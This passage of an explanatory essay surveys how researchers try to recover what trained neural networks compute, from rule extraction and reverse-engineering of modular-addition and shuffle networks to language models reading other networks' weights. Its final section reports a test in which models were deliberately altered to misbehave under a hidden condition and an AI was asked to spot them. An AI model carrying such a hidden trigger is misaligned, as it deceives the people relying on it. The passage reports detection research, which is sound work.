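He therefore separates two projects. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce a good, readable classifier, and fidelity is irrelevant because the network is just a tool for finding one. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the network, so accuracy is irrelevant. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) extends this distinction to any opaque system.

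The conflict arises only in cases that the network gets wrong, so for a network that is 94 per cent accurate it affects at most 6 per cent of cases. But these cases matter most to anyone who wants to know what a network has learned. Such mistakes could have revealed that the horse classifier relied on a watermark, and rules that corrected them would have hidden the problem.

Only the second of Zhou's projects, extraction *for* networks, directly addresses whether people can access the principles in the weights. The DNA rules are at most a partial success at that. They serve the first project better, since biologists presumably care more about promoters than about the network.

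Zhou also reports Roy's objection that rule extraction conflicts with traditional connectionism, the theory of mind that inspired these networks. Extracting rules requires reading the network's weights, and traditional connectionism does not allow for anything that reads them. The objection is relevant to Minsky's worry about access between the parts of a mind, but it does not prevent an engineer who has a copy of the weights from extracting rules.

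### Symptoms and pixels

People can understand the extracted rules largely because they already understand the inputs, such as a heart patient's age or a vote on a particular bill. For the DNA data, the researchers had to line up the promoter sequences so that the gene always starts after the fiftieth letter. That way, "a T twelve places before the start" refers to the same input unit in every example. Without this alignment, the same unit would correspond to a different place in each sequence, and a rule about it would be useless.

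Pixels, like positions in unaligned DNA, don't correspond to the same feature in every example. The rule "If pixel 312 is bright and pixel 340 is dark, the picture shows a cat" is clear, but it can fail when the cat is shifted slightly to the left, because different pixels are then bright. An extraction method can only combine the terms it is given. If those terms are pixels, a person might learn nothing about cats from even a short rule with high fidelity.

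One response is to write the rules in terms of the network's own internal features. El Mekkaoui and colleagues' method, Tree-View, converts each input into factors taken from the network's internal representation, then fits a decision tree to these factors. This gives the tree better inputs, but the hard part is now working out what each factor stands for rather than finding the rule.

### Deeper networks

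According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, most extraction methods were designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers. Decompositional methods have particular trouble with depth, because combining the rules of successive layers multiplies the number of rules. Suppose that every unit has three alternative rules with three conditions each, and that each condition refers to a unit in the layer below. A unit in the first hidden layer has 3 rules in terms of the inputs. A unit in the second has 3 × 3³ = 81, because each of its three conditions can be met in three ways. A unit in the third has 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million. Many of these will be duplicates or contradictions, but a program still has to find and remove them.

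Later methods are designed to limit this. DeepRED fits decision trees to the units of each layer in turn and prunes unimportant inputs before combining the results. REM-D merges and simplifies the rules as it goes. The running time of both can still grow exponentially with the depth of the network, a problem that ECLAIRE was designed to solve.

A bigger difficulty than speed may be that decompositional methods assume individual units stand for something, as KBANN's did by design. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that the rules may instead need to refer to patterns across groups of units, as in NETtalk. Writing a rule for every unit in such a network would make those patterns hard to see, like describing a newspaper photograph dot by dot.

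El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that methods which treat the network as a black box are the most suitable for deep networks, but warn that they give only approximations. Distillation is one such method. TREPAN learns from the network's final answer, such as "this is a 7", whereas distillation trains the tree on the network's probabilities, such as 90 per cent for a 7 and 8 per cent for a 1. The probabilities show which cases are ambiguous for the network and which answers it might confuse. Training on them may make the tree match the network more closely, but the tree still copies only the network's outputs. The claim that networks hold principles people cannot access is most plausible for deep networks, and the black-box methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend for them do the least to test it.

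Other recent methods explain single decisions rather than the whole network. LORE, for example, generates cases similar to the one in question, runs the network on them, and fits a small decision tree to the outputs. The result might show a loan applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher. This can help the applicant, but the rule holds only for similar cases, so it is far from a general principle of classification.

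Designers can also make extraction easier while they train the network. Some methods remove unneeded connections or push small weights towards zero. Tree regularisation adds a training penalty so that the network divides its inputs much as a decision tree would, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that the trees extracted afterwards are better than those from networks trained with the usual penalties. Designers therefore partly choose how far a network's behaviour can be put into rules, and Matthias's appeal to "the principles of their architecture" omits that choice.

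## Small networks whose algorithms people have tried to work out in full

Most extracted rules relate a network's inputs to its outputs and leave out the steps in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps from the network's weights and activations, and they have attempted this in full for a few small networks trained on mathematical problems. The problems are artificial, but mathematicians already know several ways to solve them, and a computer can run the network on every possible input, or as many as anyone likes. If people can recover the whole computation of any trained network, they should be able to do it for these.

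### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has more than 200,000 weights and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

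At first the network got the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, much as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that the values inside the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input number increased. This would happen if the network placed the numbers around a circle. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the network relied on only five frequencies. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

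A 12-hour clock is enough to show how. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the points on the circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

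For 10 + 5, the first gives 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, apart from rounding. The point with horizontal position 0 and vertical position 1 is at 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is the correct answer for 10 + 5 on a clock.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours at 2 and 4 o'clock score 0.87, which is not much lower. A second circle, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, helps to separate them.

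| Candidate answer | Score, 30° per hour | Score, 150° per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer scores 1 on all five circles. With 113 numbers on each circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so one circle barely separates the two. But a different wrong answer is nearest on each circle, so no wrong answer scores that high on all five.

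Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation (removing or altering part of a network to see whether its behaviour changes). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's errors much worse. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once reduced the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70 per cent. They also found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

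For this network, people recovered the steps as well as the answers, and the description is short enough to take in as a whole. Anyone with a calculator could follow it, though it is an impractical way to add. The researchers already knew the principle "add, then take the remainder" because they had chosen the task. They discovered the method the network uses to apply it. Their account isn't quite complete, since 79 hidden units don't fit the single-frequency formula well.

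Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look back through the training run for it. They found that the network built up the circular method between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while it still performed poorly on unseen pairs. Its performance on those pairs jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. For part of that time, the network contained most of a general rule that tests of its answers did not reveal.

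### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained other networks on modular addition, using modulus 59. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock, while others used a method that nobody had described before, which the researchers call the Pizza.

The Pizza method also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 5 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225° from the centre. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the direction of 45°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to. This divides the disc into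 slices like a pizza.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks therefore use several circles with different spacing, so that pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to its main circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent.

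Both methods give the right answers, but a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are, while a Clock network's doesn't. The Pizza score shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint between them moves towards the centre. On the 12-hour clock, the Pizza score for 1 + 2 would be almost four times the score for 10 + 5. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores.

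The Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in that same network, even though the network wasn't using the Clock. So a formula can fit rather well and still describe the wrong method. Nanda and colleagues' formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their network's scores, but their ablations are better evidence than the fit.

The method a network learns depends on its design. The Clock has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which a transformer's attention mechanism (the part that moves information between positions in the text) can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLUs can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention could respond to the input, and as they increased this, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock.

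Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks did neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work. So even for addition, the fully explained network is one of several kinds, and possibly not the most common.

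*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the circular method in a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise. The model learned to add numbers presented as pictures, and it too used waves and trigonometric identities.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) deals with multiplication modulo a prime number. Networks can learn this as well, but earlier researchers had found a jumble of all frequencies inside them and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. The jumble came from listing the numbers in the order that suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

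| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are listed by their exponents instead of by size, the network's weights again show a few clean frequencies, because the network is adding the exponents on a clock. Anyone who listed the numbers in this order could have read the weights, so Minsky's point that the wrong notation can hide a simple idea also applies to researchers who read weights.

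### Two accounts of the same shuffles

A harder task led to an open disagreement. A shuffle of five cards in five places is defined by where it moves the card in each place, and there are 120 possible shuffles. Doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle, and the network has to output that single shuffle. Mathematicians call this multiplying elements of a group, and addition modulo 113 is a simpler example.

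Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices (square grids of numbers). Every shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The rotations of the Clock are a special case. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. They found that two of the six sets of matrices available to the network accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in its scores. Removing the other 15 per cent left the loss unchanged.

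Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case that involves only the numbers 1 and −1. They argued that each hidden unit tests a simple fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in place 1 to place 5. (The shuffles that agree on such a fact form what mathematicians call a coset.)

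The first shuffle moves that card to an intermediate place, and the combined shuffle takes it to place 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card there to place 5. The unit can test this with one addition. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it puts the card in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it fills place 5 from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the intermediate places match, the contributions cancel and the total is 0. If the first shuffle puts the card in place 2 but the second fills place 5 from place 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

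A single unit misses some mismatches, because a ReLU turns negative totals into 0, the same output as a match. The network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to catch these. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would do better if they replaced its ReLUs with absolute values, which never turn a mismatch into 0. When they made the change, the loss fell to a tiny fraction of its former value. They saw no reason to expect this under the matrix account. They also considered most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence equally consistent with their own account, and they could not reproduce the rest.

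This result is awkward for the whole approach. Two careful teams disagreed about how a network with one hidden layer works, even though both had the weights, every possible input and a century of mathematics about the task, and both had done ablations.

### Measuring understanding by proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suggested a way to judge such accounts that relies less on the researcher's opinion. Understanding how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network is accurate, so a good explanation should give a short proof of high accuracy.

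Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The longest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Each step up in value multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. If the inputs are 21, 20, 20 and 20, the 21 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 53 per cent of the attention, and it gets more if the other numbers are smaller. A proof can use this pattern to avoid checking most inputs. One proof checks only combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and shows that the network can't do worse on the remaining inputs.

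| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation, check less | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees much less. All these networks are almost perfectly accurate, so the gap between 70.2 and 99.9 per cent measures how far the explanation falls short of the network. Across 102 types of proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

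*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, whatever technique produced the explanation. The method also offers some protection against maps flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm to a network. A map that is just a lookup table would not shorten the proof, because checking the table takes as long as running the network.

The method's guarantees get weaker as networks get larger, because trained networks contain small irregularities that no explanation covers. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination. Gross and colleagues found that this allowance grows quickly as errors pass from one part of a network to the next, and that it can reduce the guarantee to nothing even when the actual errors are small.

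Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the dispute about shuffles. They first looked for structure that both teams had missed. Each hidden unit draws on one set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and takes the same value for all shuffles that agree on some fact, as Stander and colleagues said. But neither description explains how the units work together. Wu and colleagues found that the units come in families. In each family, the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of points, and there is a unit for every pair of points.

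Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. By Wu and colleagues' count, a complete family needs at least 25 units for the common set and at least 100 for the rare one, which explains the difference.

Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs of minimum accuracy for 100 networks. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy for every network. Those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as running every input. For roughly half the networks, the new account also guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks had incomplete or irregular families. These failures were useful because they revealed that Wu and colleagues had misunderstood those networks without knowing it.

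They are careful not to call the coset account false, since a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation and someone might find a better proof. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the coset method, and got similar results. The interventions therefore support the coset account much less than they seemed to. Ablation is more useful for refuting an account of a network than for confirming one.

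### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, published a collection of tiny trained networks and invited others to explain them. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but failed to understand it that well.

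ARC's test of understanding is to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The estimate must be at least as close as one made by sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes, without using its structure.

The networks it has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest of these reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden units, here called P and Q, and ten weights. ARC built a tidy version by hand that is always right:

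- On reading the first number, P takes its value and Q takes its negative, with 0 in place of any negative result.
- On reading the second number, P becomes Q − P plus that number, and Q becomes P − Q minus that number, using the old values of P and Q and again replacing negative results with 0.
- The score for the first position is P − Q, and the score for the second is Q − P.

With the inputs 3 and 5, P is 3 and Q is 0 after the first step. In the second step, P becomes 0 − 3 + 5 = 2, and Q becomes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which the network sets to 0. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network selects the 3. In general, after the second step, P is the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and Q is the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

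The weights of the trained network have the same signs but less tidy sizes. The difference between its two scores is always a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second, and the multiples depend on which units are on. In four of the six regions to check, knowing which multiple is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, the network would always be right only if the multiples were exactly equal, and in the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore gets the answer wrong on a thin wedge of inputs where the two numbers are nearly equal. From the size of the wedge, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

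ARC also has a stricter test, which limits how many lucky coincidences an explanation may rely on. It measures them in bits, with one bit equal to the luck of calling one coin toss correctly. For this network, ARC had to check the signs of ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 (14 bits), make four comparisons (4 bits), and find two near-equalities of one part in 2,048 (11 bits each), for a total of 40 bits. ARC calls an understanding full if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training must have done to find the network, and it considers 40 bits of selection plausible.

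This rules out explanations that are just long lists of cases. In a deeper network, the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain. The test quantifies the requirement that a description be shorter than the thing it describes, but it doesn't measure whether a person could understand the description.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | ARC's understanding | Best version built by hand |
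| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | full | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial | 99% |

The 432-weight network has sixteen hidden units, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One holds the largest of the numbers before the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. Others approximate the largest number with one particular item left out. From this idea, ARC designed a network by hand that is more accurate than the trained one, though it uses 22 hidden units. But most of the other eleven units in the trained network are densely connected to one another, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in its own design.

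Some readers took up the challenge. One found that four of the hidden units closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared, but said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another found that the network becomes perfectly accurate if every number except the top two is set to zero. This reader also found that the hidden activations trace a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the position along the spiral encodes a number's position in the list. Removing almost any unit seriously damaged the network's performance. When ARC asked whether these findings could become an estimate derived from the weights, the second reader produced a more exact account, but it required a separate calculation for each combination of positions of the top two numbers. With ten places there are 90 combinations, so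 the account is closer to a list of cases than to a principle. Neither reader claimed to have met the challenge.

### Whether ARC's test is too strict

Nanda and colleagues explained a network with more than 200,000 weights, while ARC has not managed to explain one with 432, partly because the two groups set different standards for an explanation. Nanda and colleagues showed that their account fits the network and that ablation experiments support it, but they didn't use it to calculate how often the network is wrong.

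Sampling is also hard to beat as a way to estimate accuracy. A computer can run ten thousand random inputs through such a small network almost instantly, which gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation could be right in every important respect and still miss by more than that. People understand plenty of machines without being able to calculate their failure rates. In one respect, though, ARC asks for less than Gross and colleagues do, because it wants an estimate rather than a proof, and only an estimate can assume that small irregularities mostly cancel out.

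The test may be too lenient as well as too strict for judging whether people have access to a network's principles. A computer program could in theory derive an excellent estimate from the weights through millions of steps that nobody can follow. ARC accepts this, wants to automate the process, and writes that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

However, the strictness of the test doesn't explain the failure on the 432-weight network. ARC doesn't know what most of the hidden units do, so its explanation would also fall short of Nanda and colleagues' standard. The difference probably has more to do with structure than with size. The addition network repeats one idea five times, and mathematicians already had the vocabulary to describe it. The 432-weight network seems to use nearly all its units at once, in combinations that nobody has named.

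### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to take apart. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. Then they chose some simple tasks and, for each one, removed all the parts of the network that weren't needed.

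One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it. In the part of the network that remained, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. The attention mechanism uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to carry its type to the end, a procedure that a person can follow without any mathematics.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping the circuits readable in networks with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team also explained only how the networks did selected tasks, which is much less than explaining a whole network.

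Whether or not they realize it, developers who train dense networks are giving up legibility to get more ability for their money. Sparse training costs so much more for the same ability that a company that switched to it would fall far behind its competitors.

Researchers can also start from a known algorithm. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set a network's initial weights so that it carries out an explicit procedure for measuring the statistics of an image's texture. They then train it on real images but limit how far the weights can move. KBANN, which built its DNA networks from experts' rules in the 1990s, was similar but had no such limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that modelling the architecture on an algorithm isn't enough, because ordinary training can move the weights to values that have no clear relation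 to the algorithm. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a tighter limit gives a better guarantee that the network will do as well on new images as on its training set.

They claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. That qualification matters because even small changes to the weights can change the algorithm. In the XOR network, lowering B's threshold from 1.5 to 0.9 makes B fire whenever A does, so the output is always 0. Someone still has to examine the trained network to find out whether it does what its designers set it up to do.

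## Language models that read the weights of other networks

Another neural network might be able to examine a trained network for people. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asked why researchers don't simply train a model to turn a network's weights into an interpretation. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose language model could do something like this without special training. They pasted the weights of small networks into a prompt as rows of numbers and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what each network had learned to do.

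Astra named all four video games that one set of networks played and all three shapes that another set drew. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, points out that the MIT team ran most of its tests only one to four times, stated no grading rules and reported no controls for answers that came from prior knowledge. The team described its results as preliminary and released its logs, and other researchers reran the experiments within weeks.

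### Naming the game

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the game test at the Alan Turing Institute and added Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. The game networks had learned by trial and error, with the game's score as the reward. Each network receives a 10 × 10 board as separate grids for the player's piece, moving objects, obstacles and so on, then chooses a move. The prompt identifies each grid.

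Astra and Claude each named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each network. Goworek and colleagues then shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept the values but changed their positions, and both models' accuracy fell to chance. Their earlier answers therefore depended on the arrangement of the weights and not just on information about video games from their training.

Most of the useful arrangement is in the first layer, where every weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Sean Goedecke, who wrote one of the early critiques, showed that a few lines of code turn this layer into a heatmap by colouring each square according to the combined size of all the weights leaving it. A person can see the paddle in the Breakout network's heatmap, as a dark strip along the bottom row, and the maze in the Pac-Man network's heatmap.

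The pattern arises in training because a weight changes only if its connection carries a signal. If the ball never reaches a certain square, the weights for a ball on that square keep their small starting values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. It contains much more information about the game than about how the network plays it, and a network with a poor strategy could have a very similar map.

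To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on their own version of Whac-A-Mole and on two games they designed. They asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player steers a falling asteroid onto a spaceship, which fires upwards | The goal is on the bottom row, with moving hazards on the way; "up" has no effect | The spaceship fires the hazards |
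| Whac-A-Mole: the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing" | There are nine holes in a three-by-three grid, and some hold something dangerous | "Do nothing" hits the mole |
| The player is stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots | In one run, "up" and "down" must fire at targets | Missed shots wrap around the board; in two runs, the player can shoot at all |

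Astra named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs but got the central action wrong. It called the asteroid game Frogger every time, although it described the board and the goal almost correctly. Goworek and colleagues had also shown it an earlier Whac-A-Mole network, which had far less training and relied on only six holes. Astra mistook that game for a treasure hunt but located the same six holes, so it was clearly getting the layout from the weights.

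A principle for one of these networks would be an account of which features of the board decide the move, and how. Astra's descriptions identify many of the features but explain little about how they decide the move. The exception was one run out of three, in which Astra worked out the shooting. It inferred that if the player never leaves the middle row but "up" and "down" still have strong, specialised weights, those actions must do something other than move the player. That inference used more than a heatmap of the inputs.

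### Recognising and recalling

To remove the picture from the input layer, Kundu used networks that played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial arrangement. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name each game without giving it a list of candidates. Claude correctly named Pong and Freeway in all five attempts at each, and Breakout in four of five. It never named Ms. Pac-Man, and guessed Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and other games instead.

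The answer for Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, came from the output layer, whose weights favoured every action that includes "up". For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the few bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to published lists of what each byte of the console's memory holds, such as the position of the ball. It also found the bytes that stood out in the Ms. Pac-Man network, but it remembered no list that fitted them. Kundu concludes that Claude found the important bytes by reading the weights but relied on recall to name them.

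Claude can also rely on recall even when the evidence contradicts it. In another experiment, Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that a network's size wouldn't reveal its task. He accidentally chose the exact size used by LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In the pole-balancing network, some outputs came in matching pairs because of how Kundu had added the extra ones. Claude found the pairs every time and explained them as the lander's two side engines.

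Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, which are closer to the networks in the original claim. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights without class names or tools. One network sorted satellite pictures into six kinds of land cover with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Claude found a feature it called "dark green" and correctly calculated that this feature favours output 4. That output is trees, but Claude labelled it "frog" because it mistook the network for one trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

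Ahmed also took a network that really was trained on CIFAR-10 and renumbered its outputs, which did not change its accuracy. The vehicles moved from outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found that these four belonged together but named them by the standard order, so it called the car a deer and the truck a horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. Ahmed ran this test only once, but a reader that had followed the visual features through the network would not have needed the standard order.

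Any reader would face part of this difficulty. Weights record how some numbers depend on others, and something outside the network has to connect output 4 with trees. A designer can do this by running the network on a folder of satellite pictures, which is part of what inspection means, but Ahmed didn't let Claude run it. Claude also had no calculator, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader.

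Tools help with some questions. Kundu let Claude analyse weights with Python, but not run the network. In all 15 attempts, Claude found the part of a small language model that copies earlier text. It used matrix calculations that human researchers had developed for this purpose, although the prompt didn't suggest them. But when asked what language each model had learned, it said "English" all 15 times, although two of the three models had learned Python code and romanised Japanese. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who thinks such abilities probably emerged only because the models had trained on earlier experiments by people. If so, language models may speed up people's existing methods without solving the cases where those methods fail.

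### Networks written from a plan

The most complete success in these studies involves a network that nobody trained. Astra can also write weights. Given the rules and source code of Breakout, it produced a working network in a single reply, without running any code. This weakens an old objection, which the essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces to Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1988, that weights look so meaningless that training seems the only possible way to program a network.

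Astra's Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude and Astra, separately, to turn the network back into a Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

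Reading the weights also showed that the network has no connections from the bricks, so it plays a brick-breaking game without using any information about where the bricks are. Someone watching it play might not guess this. Its principle is to go where the ball will land, which a person can understand and follow. Claude and Astra also translated much worse networks that other language models had written, including one that scored about 1 point, and the programs reproduced those networks' mistakes. So Claude and Astra were describing the networks they were given rather than a sensible way to play Breakout.

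This success doesn't carry over to trained weights, because Astra first worked out a strategy for Breakout and then chose weights to implement it. The translation back into Python therefore recovered a plan that already existed. In a network that learned the game by trial and error, nearly all the weights are in use, and no one designed what each unit does.

The sizes of the weights matter too. For example, a unit's output might rise smoothly from 0 and level off at 1 as its total grows. With a weight of 200, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, and so does an input of 2. The output depends only on whether the input is positive, so a single "if" can replace the unit. With a weight of 0.08, which is typical of the trained network, the same inputs give outputs of about 0.08 and 0.16. The output now varies with the size of the input, and the next layer combines it with the outputs of all the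 other units, so replacing the unit with an "if" would change what the network does.

The decision units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, and they always switch fully on or off. The decision units in Claude's Breakout network have weights of 3 and −3, and rules match that network exactly only on boards that can occur in a real game. Units in trained networks are much further from switching fully on or off.

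The comparison between written and trained networks isn't entirely fair, because the models could use Python when they translated the Breakout network, while Astra read the three new games without any tools. This may explain some of the gap. But work on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained to keep few connections, suggests that sparseness makes a real difference for human readers too.

Writing a network from a plan worked poorly for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks for this task without showing it any images. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Matching each image to the closest average digit image gets 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same design gets 97 per cent. Lillicrap and Kording had suggested that people would understand trained networks once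 they could write a strong image classifier themselves instead of training one. By that test, Astra's knowledge of digits falls well short of what a small trained network holds.

### Picking out an altered network

The descriptions were least informative where an inspector would need them most. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models in plain text, with no means of running code. They had altered one model in each pair to misbehave under a particular condition, and they asked Astra to identify it. Astra was right in all 10 runs when they had mixed the alteration into the whole of training, but in only 7 of 10 when they had added it afterwards. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17 per cent of the time.

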